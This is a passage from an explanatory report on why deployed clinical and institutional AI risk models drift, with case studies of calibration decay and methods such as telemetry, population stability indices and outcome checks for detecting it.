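# Maintenance and monitoring capacity as a condition for deploying AI safely in institutions

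## What does keeping a deployed AI system safe involve?

Maintenance capacity is the staff, data, tools, money and authority that an institution has to monitor, update, stop and retire an artificial intelligence (AI) system it runs. Hospitals use such systems to spot patients who are getting worse, and public agencies use them to sort applications or look for fraud. Tests before launch measure how one version of a system performs on data from one period, among staff who work in a particular way. The system then stays in use for years, during which the version, the data or the way staff work may change.

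The deployer is the institution that uses an AI system in its own work, and the developer is the company or team that built it, often a vendor. The European Commission's *Article 3*, a page of definitions from the EU's AI Act, makes nearly the same distinction. It defines a deployer as a person or body using a system "under its authority" for anything but private purposes. The Act's word for the developer is "provider". A hospital that builds its own system and puts it into service is both developer and deployer.

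### A deterioration score over three years

A hypothetical hospital buys a deterioration score from a vendor. Every hour, the software uses each ward patient's laboratory results, vital signs and nursing entries to estimate the probability that the patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. If the probability is 20% or more, it pages a rapid response team. The hospital tests the score on last year's patient records, is satisfied with the results and switches it on.

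Seven months later the laboratory gives one of its blood tests a new code. The score's software still looks up the old code, finds no result and substitutes a normal value. Nothing crashes, but some very sick patients now get lower scores than they should. Anyone who watched the share of missing results would see the fault on the first day, and the repair would take an afternoon. That share is an example of telemetry, the operational signals available before patients' outcomes are known. Checking telemetry is part of monitoring, the repeated measurement of a system in use, including its inputs, outputs, accuracy and effects. Real code changes can be more awkward. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, note that COVID-19 had no diagnosis code of its own in the international classification until April 2020, so earlier cases were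 recorded as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress.

In the second year, the nursing department introduces a new form. Under the old one, nurses recorded an extra alertness check mainly when a patient worried them, so an entry's mere presence signaled danger, and the model gave it weight. The new form requires the check for everyone. The telemetry looks better because fewer entries are missing, but scores rise across the ward and the team answers more and more needless pages. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) calls this a clinical presence shift, a change in when and what staff record that alters both the observed data and their relation to the outcome, even if the patients haven't changed.

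To find this fault, the hospital needs outcome labels, which are records of what happened to patients, in this case deaths and transfers to intensive care. It compares its predictions with these labels and then roughly halves every score. This recalibration is the smallest kind of update. It adjusts predicted risks to match current outcomes without rebuilding the model.

Larger updates usually come from the vendor. Late in the second year, a new version arrives, trained on data from hospitals that already use the newer kind of form. The hospital's own correction is still in place, so every score is corrected twice and comes out at half its proper size. The hospital did not compare the versions or keep the old one ready, so it cannot go back to it (a rollback). *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) lists new model versions and changes in record templates among the ways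 a clinical system changes after deployment.

One night in the third year, a patient whose true risk is about 30% gets a score of 15%, so the system doesn't send a page. The night nurses have got used to waiting for the page, and staff on the morning round find the patient in shock. This is an incident, an event in which a system's behaviour caused or could have caused harm. To respond, the hospital needs someone with the authority to switch the score off at once. It also needs a fallback, a way for the ward to work without the score, such as a paper chart of vital signs. Staff then have to look for other patients the score missed and write a post-mortem, an account of what failed, when anyone noticed and what the hospital changed.

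A few months later, the hospital decides that the score is not worth its upkeep. Retirement, the planned and permanent withdrawal of a system, involves more than switching it off. Bed managers have started to use the scores to plan staffing, the vendor holds patient data, and the family of the patient in shock may ask for the records.

The four tasks of maintenance are monitoring, updating, incident response and retirement. The *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of a voluntary risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes all four in a single item, some under different names. The item covers monitoring plans together with "appeal and override, decommissioning, incident response, recovery, and change management".

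Neither the vendor nor the hospital could have done the work alone. The hospital knew its forms and its patients' outcomes, but only the vendor knew what retraining had changed in the model, and the vendor had never seen the nursing form or the hospital's correction. NIST describes this as common in AI projects, where those in charge of one part "often do not have full visibility or control over other parts".

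### Ranking patients and estimating their risk

A model's scores can be half what they should be for months without anyone noticing, because the best-known measure of accuracy does not detect the error. That measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a random case with the outcome scores higher than a random case without it. It measures discrimination, which is how well the model ranks cases, and halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged.

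| Patient | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proper score (%) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 15 | 25 | 30 | 40 | 60 |
| Score after double correction (%) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 15 | 20 | 30 |
| Deteriorated | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | yes | no | yes |

Two patients with the outcome and eight without make 16 pairs. J outscores all eight patients without the outcome, and H outscores seven of them, all but I. The AUROC is therefore 15/16, or about 0.94. Halving every score doesn't change their order, so the AUROC stays the same.

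A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match observed frequencies, so that about 20 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% deteriorate. The proper scores add up to 200%, or two expected deteriorations, and two patients did deteriorate. The halved scores add up to only one expected deterioration. With the threshold at 20%, the team visits G, H, I and J if it uses the proper scores, but only I and J if it uses the halved ones, so it doesn't see H until morning.

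Ten patients can illustrate the arithmetic, but judging a model takes far more. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) cites a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without for a precise calibration curve. On a ward where 4% of patients deteriorate, it would take about 5,000 patients to observe 200 who do.

Miscalibration of this sort has large effects in practice. Van Calster and colleagues describe a comparison of two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk in 2 million UK patients. The models had nearly the same AUROC, 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but the Framingham model overestimated risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for QRISK2. Buyers often cannot see such a difference in the published evidence, because calibration is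 the measure that studies of machine-learning prediction models most commonly leave out, according to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of risk models in cardiac surgery.

Analysts summarise calibration with a straight line on the scale of log-odds, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* applies this model to hospital readmissions:

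logit(observed risk) = a + b × logit(predicted risk)

If a straight line accurately describes the relationship between observed and predicted risk, a = 0 and b = 1 mean that the two are equal at every level, which is perfect calibration. A positive a means the model underestimates risk overall, and a negative a means it overestimates risk. A slope b below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. Analysts usually fix b at 1 when estimating a, so that a measures only the overall error.

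*Validation of the UB‐ROSC Score for Predicting OHCA Survival in Chiayi City* reports both numbers for a score that predicts whether a patient's circulation will return after a cardiac arrest outside hospital. In the Taiwanese city, the slope b was 0.90 and its confidence interval included 1, so there was no sign of a problem with the slope. But the intercept a was +0.71. With b at 1, a predicted chance of 20% would then correspond to a real one of about 34%, so the probabilities needed local recalibration before doctors could act on them.

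A model can be miscalibrated even when its calibration intercept (a) is 0 and its slope (b) is 1. Van Calster and colleagues class these values as evidence of only "weak" calibration, because the true relation may bend away from the straight line, with errors in one range of risk offsetting errors in another. Plotting the calibration curve can reveal these errors if there are enough patients.

### What changes when data drift

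Drift is a change over time in the data a model receives, or in how those data relate to the outcome, that can make the model less accurate. Write X for the inputs and Y for the outcome. The three basic kinds differ in which probability changes:

- **P(X), the inputs.** The hospital opens a ward for the elderly and the average patient is ten years older, though an 80-year-old with given vital signs runs the same risk as before.
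- **P(Y), the outcome rate.** A bad influenza winter doubles the share of patients who deteriorate from 4% to 8%, while those who deteriorate show the same signs as ever.
- **P(Y|X), the relation.** Doctors adopt a new treatment protocol, and patients with the same signs now do better than the patients in the training data did.

Bayes' theorem gives the exact effect of the influenza winter on calibration. If P(Y) changes while the signs of illness stay the same, every patient's log-odds shift by the same constant. For a model that was well calibrated before, the rise from 4% to 8% moves a from 0 to about 0.74 and leaves b at 1 and the ranking of patients unchanged. P(Y|X) also changes when P(Y) does, so the three kinds of shift are less separate than the notation suggests. Butler and colleagues go further and hold that most shifts in healthcare are mixed. The new nursing form was an example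 of a mixed shift.

Knowing the kind of drift is also not enough to choose the right repair. Butler and colleagues imagine a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. Investigators see that the input data differ and reweight them, but this helps little. The two hospitals use different monitoring equipment, so the measurements needed correcting instead. A deployer that has only noticed a fall in accuracy likewise doesn't know which repair is needed. The cause may not even be drift, since a vendor's new version can change the model while the data stay the same.

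### How far practice has got

Much of this work has no settled method. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, NIST AI 800-4, March 2026) documents the gaps. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025, one for 33 federal staff, one for 26 outside specialists and one with 157 attendees. In all, about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies took part. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme, and the team did the same with excerpts from 87 papers.

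The result is six categories of monitoring. The trouble with the nursing form falls under functionality monitoring, which checks whether the system still works as intended. Operational monitoring covers the infrastructure, such as the feed from the laboratory. Human factors monitoring covers how people and the system work together, which would include the night nurses' habit of waiting for the page. The other three categories are security, compliance and large-scale impacts on society.

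Rao and colleagues also found five groups of obstacles that recur whatever an institution monitors:

- a lack of trusted methods and tools
- poor visibility into systems, and little sharing of information about them
- the pace of change
- incentives and organisational culture
- the cost of the work and the shortage of qualified staff

Overall, they judge that best practices, validated methods and common terminology are still at an early stage. Some participants asked very basic questions, such as "If anything is found, who can act on it?"

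The exercise was qualitative, so it records what practitioners find hard but not how often institutions fail to monitor or how often monitoring prevents harm. It also focuses mainly on generative AI, where there is often no correct answer to check outputs against. The hospital in the example can check its system more easily because it records deaths and transfers to intensive care.

### Good practice or precondition

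Few people in the field dispute that monitoring is good practice. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that it should be routine, and cite a review in which only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. A hospital can agree that monitoring is needed and still start using an AI tool months before it plans to have any monitoring in place.

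The stronger claim examined here is that an institution should not deploy an AI system unless it already has the capacity to maintain it. That capacity includes being able to update, stop and retire the system as well as monitor it. Marcus Schabacker, who heads the US patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, came close to this claim at a conference in November 2026. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), Schabacker advised hospitals that buy a device to work out how staff would notice a failure and which of them could switch it off, and named authority as something to decide before introducing a tool. This is advice on what to prepare, whereas the claim examined here would also require a hospital without answers to hold off on deployment.

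Institutions have practical reasons to arrange maintenance and monitoring before they deploy an AI system. Hospital staff can recognise a rise in missing blood results only if someone measured the normal level at the start. A hospital can negotiate for notice of new versions much more easily while it is choosing a vendor than after its wards depend on the product. Staff who have stopped using the paper chart will be slow with it when they need it as a backup.

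The strong claim could be wrong even if the weak one is right. In a small hospital with no data analyst and too few nurses at night, an unmaintained score might flag patients the staff would otherwise miss, even after two years of drift. Refusing to use it would then lead to deaths too. The hospital might also rely on the vendor or a larger neighbour for maintenance instead of building its own capacity, and the cost of that work determines how many institutions must choose between an unmaintained score and none. But the small hospital's case for using the score depends on it staying better than the fallback, and therefore on how fast a model gets worse without maintenance.

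## Why do models that nobody has changed get worse, and how often?

A model that nobody has changed gives the same score for the same inputs in its fifth year as on its first day. If the patients, their care and their records all stayed as they were in the developers' data, the model's expected accuracy wouldn't change either, so a decline has to start outside the model. Four things commonly change: the people a system scores, the care or service they receive, the way staff record data, and the outcomes once staff act on the predictions.

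### Changed patients and changed care

The US Veterans Health Administration uses a score called Care Assessment Needs to estimate the chance that a veteran will die or be hospitalized within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) applied one fixed version of the score to the records of 7.2 million veterans from 2016 to 2021. Among the tenth of veterans with the highest scores each year, the share who died or were hospitalized within 90 days fell from 18.3% in 2016 to 14.3% in 2020. Kolla and colleagues put the increase in false alarms at 18,288 veterans.

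Almost all of that fall happened because deaths and hospital stays became rarer. They went from 3.76% of veterans to 2.97%, perhaps because people stayed away from hospitals during the pandemic. The score caught about 48% of these cases in both years. Since the flagged group is always a tenth of all veterans, the expected share of true alarms in 2020 is 0.484 × 2.97% / 10%, or 14.4%. Staff who worked through the list would have met more people who didn't need them. The score still sorted veterans about as well as before, with a stable AUROC, although the predicted probabilities no longer matched outcomes in the highest-risk groups.

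Better care can have a larger effect. EuroSCORE is a formula that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes its performance in 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the average predicted risk was 5.6%, while 4.1% of patients died. By the end, the average prediction had risen to 7.6% and mortality had fallen to 2.8%, so the factor by which the formula overestimated risk had grown from 1.4 to 2.7. Predictions rose because patients were older and more of them had had a recent heart attack. Improvements in anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare kept more patients alive, and may have made surgeons more willing to operate on sicker people. The AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline.

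A change in care can also remove a model's inputs. Cancer practices at the University of Pennsylvania use an algorithm called Conversation Connect, which uses 159 items in a patient's record to estimate their chance of dying within 180 days. If the chance is 10% or more, it prompts the oncologist to consider talking with the patient about end-of-life wishes. *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* (Parikh, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared the algorithm's performance before and during the pandemic, using 237,336 patient encounters from 2019 and 2020. Before March 2020 it missed 41.0% of the patients who went on to die, and from June to December 2020 it missed 57.5%.

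The patients' ages, other illnesses and overall mortality were similar across the periods. But video and telephone visits had gone from almost none to 26.4% of encounters, and the share of encounters with no preceding blood test had risen from 17.7% to 24.1%. The average score was 1.5% for encounters without a preceding test and 14.0% for the rest. Before the pandemic, a cancer patient with no recent blood tests was probably doing well, but by the autumn of 2020 such a patient could be very sick and staying at home.

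The size of the decline depends on the measure. KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money* gives it as 7 percentage points but doesn't name the measure. It also reports, from an interview with Parikh, that the tool failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation. The nearest figure in the preprint is a 6.5-point fall, from 34.7% to 28.2%, in the share of encounters flagged as above the 10% threshold. The miss rate rose by 16.5 points. The abstract of the journal version, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), reports a substantial and sustained fall in the identification of high-risk patients but no marked decline in calibration or overall discrimination, so a hospital that tracked only the AUROC, a measure of discrimination, could have missed the problem.

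### Changed records, and predictions that change the outcome

Sometimes a model gets worse when only the way data is recorded has changed. *Evaluating Model Performance* (Zhou, Chen and Lipton, 2023) cites an analysis of a well-known set of intensive care records, which found that the AUROC of mortality models fell suddenly in 2008, coinciding with a change of records system. Changing the company that runs a hospital's laboratory tests can have a similar effect, according to KFF Health News.

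Van Calster and colleagues point out that a model's predictions can get worse when staff measure an input more strictly than its developers did. A model that learned from sloppy blood pressure readings gives blood pressure too little weight, and that weight doesn't change when the readings improve. A study of surgical patients, *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms*, found that anaesthetists began to record a standard grade of the patient's overall health more often when the pandemic started. The better record-keeping continued after the second wave, even though the mix of operations had almost returned to normal.

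The fourth cause is the model's own success in helping staff prevent the outcomes it predicts. Suppose that 100 ward patients each have a 30% risk of deteriorating and the model correctly scores them at 30%. A response team visits them because of the score and prevents half of the expected deteriorations, so 15 patients deteriorate instead of 30. In the records, the score now looks twice as high as it should be, although it was right about the risk without the team. If the hospital recalibrates the model on those records, similar patients will score 15%, which is below the 20% threshold in the earlier example. The team will not visit them, and the number who deteriorate will return to 30 in 100.

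The hospital can't settle this from its records, because they don't show what would have happened to the same patients without treatment. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports on a simulation that estimated the size of the effect for models predicting death and acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. After being retrained once on data that its own use had altered, a model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of patients without the outcome whom it correctly leaves unflagged. A mortality model also lost 8% to 15% of its specificity after a kidney-injury model had been in use. When both ran at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

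### Four systems in routine use

How much each of these causes contributes in ordinary use is harder to establish, because most evaluations cover a single period. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, July 2026) followed four clinical systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after launch. Nobody retrained the models, moved their thresholds or changed their purpose in that time.

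System A (1.24 million predictions) estimated the risk that a ward patient would need intensive care within 24 hours, so it was similar to the hypothetical hospital's deterioration score. System B (410,000) sorted emergency and ward patients by their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. System C (96,000) supported diagnosis in outpatient clinics, and System D (68,000) used measurements from CT and MR scans to predict a bad outcome within 30 days. All four met the organisation's criteria before launch. Each cell in the table gives the value at validation, then in the first six months of use, then in the months after that.

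| System | AUROC | Calibration slope (b) | Calibration intercept (a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, deterioration | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 0.02, −0.18, −0.36 |
| B, sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 0.01, −0.21, −0.41 |
| C, diagnosis | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | −0.01, −0.09, −0.17 |
| D, imaging | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 0.00, −0.08, −0.19 |

Calibration usually worsened before discrimination did. In the first six months, System A's AUROC fell by only 0.01, while its calibration slope fell from 1.01 to 0.88. The average slope across the four systems had already dropped by 0.08 after three months. System D was the exception, as its AUROC fell the most, by 0.07, but its slope ended closest to 1.

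To see what System A's later values would mean for a patient, assume that Kopanitsa fitted the slope and the intercept together. The log-odds of an 80% prediction are 1.386, so

logit(observed risk) = −0.36 + 0.71 × 1.386 = 0.624

which is a real risk of about 65%. A prediction of 5% would correspond to about 8%, and predictions near 22% would still be right. A ward that pages its team at 20% would hardly notice the change, but a doctor who took 80% at face value would overrate the danger. The assumption matters. If Kopanitsa held the slope at 1 when estimating the intercept, as analysts usually do, the two numbers don't belong in one equation, and −0.36 means only that the system overestimated risk on the whole.

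Missing and late data tracked the decay better than changes in the patients did, which is the study's most useful finding for a deployer. Kopanitsa regressed each system's calibration slope on a set of indicators, with the indicators on a common scale. For System A, the coefficient was −0.42 for missing inputs and −0.35 for late ones, so calibration was worse in periods with more missing or late data. The coefficient for changes in patient demographics was −0.05, with a confidence interval that included zero. Missing inputs were clearly associated with calibration in all four systems, late data in all but System C, and demographics in none. The outcome rate had a modest association in Systems A and B.

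In Systems A and B, the missing data were mostly recent vital signs, laboratory results still pending when the model ran, and forms that depended on staff finishing another step. A hospital can see these problems the same day and can often fix them without changing the model. Outcome labels took up to three days to arrive for System A and two to eight weeks for System C.

This evidence comes from one author's study of one organisation, and the systems are anonymous, so other buyers can't tell whether they own one of them. The associations don't show that missing data caused the decay. A staff shortage at the hospital, for example, could both delay results and alter outcomes. If the regressions for single systems used monthly values, each had at most 24 data points. Kopanitsa also excluded systems that someone had retrained or often adjusted, which may have removed the systems that declined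 most, or those with the most attentive owners.

Kopanitsa also did not model the systems' own effect on outcomes. Systems A and B, whose slopes fell furthest, are the two that alert ward or emergency staff to high-risk patients. If those alerts led to treatment that kept some patients out of intensive care or prevented some cases of sepsis, the slopes would fall even with a perfect data feed, so part of the measured decay could reflect successful treatment.

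System A's results are only partly reassuring for a small hospital that wants to run a deterioration score without maintaining it. With an AUROC of 0.78, the system still ranked patients usefully, so a night nurse who used the scores only to decide whom to visit first would have lost little, but a team that relied on the probabilities would have lost more.

### How long models last

Another long follow-up comes from the veterans' hospitals that use the Care Assessment Needs score. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), Davis and colleagues built seven models from admissions in 2003 and tested each on the following nine years. All seven ranked patients about equally well throughout, with an AUROC of roughly 0.75, but increasingly overestimated risk, mainly because kidney injury fell from 7.7% of admissions to 6.2%. If only that rate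 had changed, every patient's log-odds would have dropped by 0.23, and a predicted risk of 20% would have meant an actual risk of about 16.5%, which is a small error for a nine-year-old model. In her thesis, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (2017), Davis also found steady ranking and worsening calibration in models of death within 30 days of admission.

Some models deteriorate even less. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024), Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues trained six models on older records from two German hospitals, one each for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at each hospital, and tested them on later years up to 2021. The AUROC did not change significantly from year to year for any of the six. Only the kidney-injury models kept their calibration, but the shift in the others made no detectable difference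 to their net benefit, a measure that counts correctly flagged patients and subtracts false alarms, which weigh more when the risk threshold for flagging is higher.

Alerts didn't surge during the pandemic either. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues contrast this with another sepsis model, which a hospital shut down after the alert rate more than doubled. Most of the team work for Dedalus, which sells hospital software, so some caution is warranted. A more important limit is that they replayed stored records. Nobody was acting on the scores, so the models couldn't change the outcomes, and a replay may not reproduce delays, such as a result arriving two hours late. Davis and colleagues also tested their models on past admissions. Kopanitsa's systems ran live, which may be part of why they look worse.

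Other results point the same way as the German ones, at least over shorter periods:

- The Care Assessment Needs score showed no significant drift on any of six measures between 2016 and 2018, before the pandemic.
- Four models of death in hospital, tested on 1.83 million discharge records from Maryland, stayed effective for more than a year after training and then declined gradually, according to Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*.
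- A model of death within 12 months of a lung cancer diagnosis kept its calibration in later patients without any adjustment, and had an AUROC of 0.840, according to the 2026 study *Stage Migration, Treatment Patterns, and Machine Learning-Based Prediction of 12-Month Mortality*.

The lung cancer model used only facts known at diagnosis. That may have helped, since a diagnosis happens once and the model didn't depend on an hourly feed of nursing entries. One model isn't enough to tell whether that was the reason.

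The evidence conflicts on which type of model holds up best over time. In the veterans' kidney-injury study, overestimation grew over the years for the regression models but stayed small and stable for a random forest and a neural network. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* (Alabi, Akinpeloye and colleagues, 2025) reviews a study of unplanned readmissions at 38 Japanese hospitals in which logistic regression held up best. On data from later years, its calibration slope stayed near 1, while tree-based models had slopes of 0.88 to 0.93 and deep neural networks underestimated the risk of the patients in most danger. Both results could be right, because the studies predicted different outcomes and the Japanese study tested its models one to four years after the training data, compared with up to nine for the American one.

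Clinical foundation models are a newer approach that might reduce this deterioration. Developers first train such a model on the records of very many patients, without a particular prediction in mind, and then adapt it to each task with fewer examples. In theory, broad training should make a model less dependent on the practices of one hospital in one year. In their review, Alabi and colleagues describe a study that trained a model on the records of 2.57 million patients and tested it across hospitals and time periods. With few labelled examples, the foundation model's discrimination was about 13% better than that of conventional models. However, the study did not report calibration in full, and the review concludes that models of this type improved calibration only after local recalibration. These findings are evidence that foundation models can be adapted with few labelled examples, but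 much weaker evidence that they can go without maintenance, because calibration usually drifts first.

### The 91% figure

The most striking number in this literature is much higher than the clinical results would suggest. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, found that models got worse with age in 91% of 128 cases. They paired four common types of model with 32 sets of data and simulated some 20,000 deployments. In each one, they trained a model on a year of data up to a random date and tested it some days, months or years later. Their measure was the ratio

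relative error = (mean squared error at the later date) / (mean squared error at launch)

so that a value of 2 means the squared error has doubled.

None of the 32 datasets came from a clinical risk model. Fifteen covered flight delays at American airports, eleven covered next-day stock prices, four covered waiting times for examinations at outpatient facilities, and two covered the weather in Basel. Stock prices are a hard test for an ageing model because a price that keeps rising soon leaves the range of the training data, and a random forest can't predict a value higher than any it was trained on. Hospital mortality doesn't keep rising like that. Vela and colleagues also give no threshold for counting a case as degradation, so the 91% could include many small changes.

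In the tests by Vela and colleagues, some pairs of model and dataset stayed accurate for several years. On one dataset, a neural network performed well for a year and then broke down, while a simple regression trained on the same data remained accurate throughout. They conclude that drift in the data cannot by itself explain such failures. That is right if it means that the same change can ruin one model but not another. Some change is still necessary, though, because a fixed model's expected error would be constant in a world that stayed the same. They had chosen data without abrupt changes in the quantity to be predicted, but its relation to the inputs could still have changed gradually.

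These studies can't give a rate for deployed systems, because none of them drew a random sample. The cases also aren't independent, since the seven kidney-injury models all faced the same fall in kidney injury and are closer to one observation than to seven. Calibration worsened in all four of Kopanitsa's systems, in all the veterans' kidney-injury models, in EuroSCORE and in four of the six German models. Ranking held up much better. A hospital can probably expect its predicted risks to need adjustment within a year or two, and its ranking to last longer unless a new records system or an epidemic changes the inputs all at once. The evidence is weaker for public agencies, because all the deployed systems in these studies belong to health care. People may also change their behaviour to avoid being flagged by a fraud score, so hospital figures could be too optimistic for such scores.

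### Decay or a poor model from the start

A low score on an accuracy test doesn't show that a model has decayed. The Epic Sepsis Model, a proprietary tool that many American hospitals adopted, is a common example of failing clinical AI. Wong, Otles and colleagues published an outside evaluation of it in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. Kopanitsa cites this among the evaluations that found poor discrimination and calibration in routine use, and notes that people often treat such cases as failures of transport, meaning that a model works where its developers built it and fails elsewhere. An evaluation of one period can't show a decline, because the model may have performed just as badly at that hospital on its first day.

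A model can lose more accuracy when it is moved to a new setting than over years of use. Van Calster and colleagues report an outside test of 104 models of cardiovascular disease, whose median AUROC was 0.76 in the developers' data and 0.64 in the new data. About a third of the drop arose because the new patients were more alike, which makes them harder for any model to rank. The rest of the drop, about 0.08, is slightly more than System D lost in up to two years.

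Repairing a data feed may restore a model that used to work, but a model that never ranked the hospital's own patients well has no earlier accuracy to restore, so it makes sense to replace it or do without. To tell the two cases apart, the hospital needs to measure the model's accuracy on its own wards in the first weeks of use.

Generative AI needs such a baseline even more, because its answers to the same question can vary within minutes. KFF Health News reports that a team at Mass General Brigham in Boston, testing a tool that finds research on genetic variants, got different results when it asked the same question several times within a short period. Guan and colleagues cite an older test in which GPT-4, given the same radiology exam questions several months apart, chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Without a repeat on the same day, nobody can tell how much of that difference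 was due to the time between the tests.

A model can also be poor from the start and look good for years. Van Calster and colleagues describe a deep learning model that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were similar in age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner and the priority of the doctor's order, it fell to 0.52, barely better than chance. Much of the model's apparent skill came from how the hospital handled patients it already suspected of having a fracture. If that hospital bought new scanners, the model's accuracy could fall sharply within a week, and staff would reasonably attribute the fall to drift.

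## How can an institution tell that a system has drifted?

Every method for detecting drift compares a system's recent behaviour with a record of how it behaved before. The methods differ mainly in the data they need. A fault in a data feed can show up in the system's own logs the same day, but a loss of accuracy shows up directly only in outcome labels, which may take weeks to arrive. An institution therefore needs logs to catch faults early and labels to check whether the system's predictions are right.

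Many institutions have no fixed routine for monitoring their models. Most institutions in the interview study *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* did it ad hoc. One chief medical informatics officer recalled that about five years earlier nobody monitored anything, so the first rule was to "just check it once a year at least for right now".

### Telemetry

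Telemetry is the easiest kind of monitoring to start with. A hospital counts the predictions its system makes each day, the missing and late inputs, and the software errors, and compares each count with its usual level. Kopanitsa found that calibration was worse when more inputs were missing or late, which is a good reason to set up these counts first.

In *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice*, Faust, Wilson and colleagues (2024) describe how their team at the Mayo Clinic monitored Control Tower, a model that Mayo introduced in 2018 to predict which inpatients need palliative care. The model uses 126 inputs and makes about 80,000 predictions a day. The team spent six months building a web application that displays the model's scores, its inputs, the share of missing values and the number of daily predictions. Four people took monthly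 turns checking the application every Monday and Thursday. Each check took five to ten minutes if nothing was wrong.

Most of the errors came from the computer systems around the model. Someone restarted a server without telling the team, and a nightly database update overran and spoiled the morning's scores. One fault closely resembled the changed laboratory code in the hypothetical hospital. Tests for troponin, a protein that signals heart damage, seemed to become rarer because the laboratory had adopted a new code that was absent from the training data. The team fixed the problem by linking the new code to the old input.

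Telemetry doesn't reveal a fault when complete data arrive on time but their meaning has changed, as with the hypothetical hospital's nursing form. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) examines when data that a system produces as a by-product can support claims about its performance. Uptime alone can't support such claims, because a system can run without interruption and still misjudge patients. False alarms mostly come from ordinary changes in activity, such as weekends and planned software upgrades. Comparing Mondays with earlier Mondays and keeping a calendar of planned work prevents many of them.

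### Comparing the inputs

A hospital that stores its model's inputs can also check whether their distribution has changed. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI). The analyst divides an input into bands and compares the share of patients in each band with the share at launch:

PSI = sum over all bands of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

The index is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the two distributions move apart. Suppose the hypothetical hospital opens its ward for the elderly:

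| Age | Share at launch | Share now | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 20% | 10% | −0.10 × ln(0.10/0.20) = 0.069 |
| 50 to 69 | 40% | 35% | −0.05 × ln(0.35/0.40) = 0.007 |
| 70 and over | 40% | 55% | 0.15 × ln(0.55/0.40) = 0.048 |

The PSI is about 0.12. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI*, a guide to medical AI ethics policy for smaller companies, gives 0.25 as an example of an alert threshold, so this change would not raise an alarm. The lack of an alarm may be appropriate, since an older patient with given vital signs may run the same risk as before. But the same threshold can miss a serious fault. If the share of missing blood results rises from 5% to 20%, the PSI is only 0.23.

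In small samples the index has the opposite problem and can raise false alarms. With ten bands and a large baseline, chance alone produces an average PSI of roughly 9 divided by the number of new patients. This is a harmless 0.02 for 400 patients but more than 0.22 for 40, so a small ward that checked every week would see many false alarms. A threshold that works for monthly checks at one hospital can therefore be useless for weekly checks at another.

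Statistical tests take sample size into account, but they produce false alarms when an institution runs many of them. The Mayo team tested the history of each input at a significance level of 0.05. With 126 inputs and no drift, such tests would flag about six inputs on average (126 × 0.05 = 6.3). If the inputs were independent, the chance of at least one being flagged would be more than 99%. Dolin and colleagues recommend procedures that limit the share of false alarms among all alarms, even as new tests are added. The Mayo team also ranked the inputs by their importance to the model, so that whoever was on duty could investigate the important ones first.

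Comparing inputs over time doesn't reveal a change in how they relate to the outcome. If a new treatment halves the risk for patients with the same vital signs, the inputs look the same as before. Averages also hide single bad records. Guan and colleagues distinguish gradual shifts from anomalies such as one extreme laboratory value, which can produce a confident but wrong prediction for one patient without shifting the distribution. Checking each record as it arrives is a better way to catch these anomalies. An analyst who always compares this month with last month can also miss slow drift, and so has to keep comparing against the original baseline.

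### Checking predictions against outcomes

Once the hospital knows which patients deteriorated, it can measure the system's accuracy directly. The simplest check is to compare the sum of the predicted risks with the number of patients who deteriorated. The hospital can then calculate the AUROC, the calibration slope and the share of deteriorations that the system flagged.

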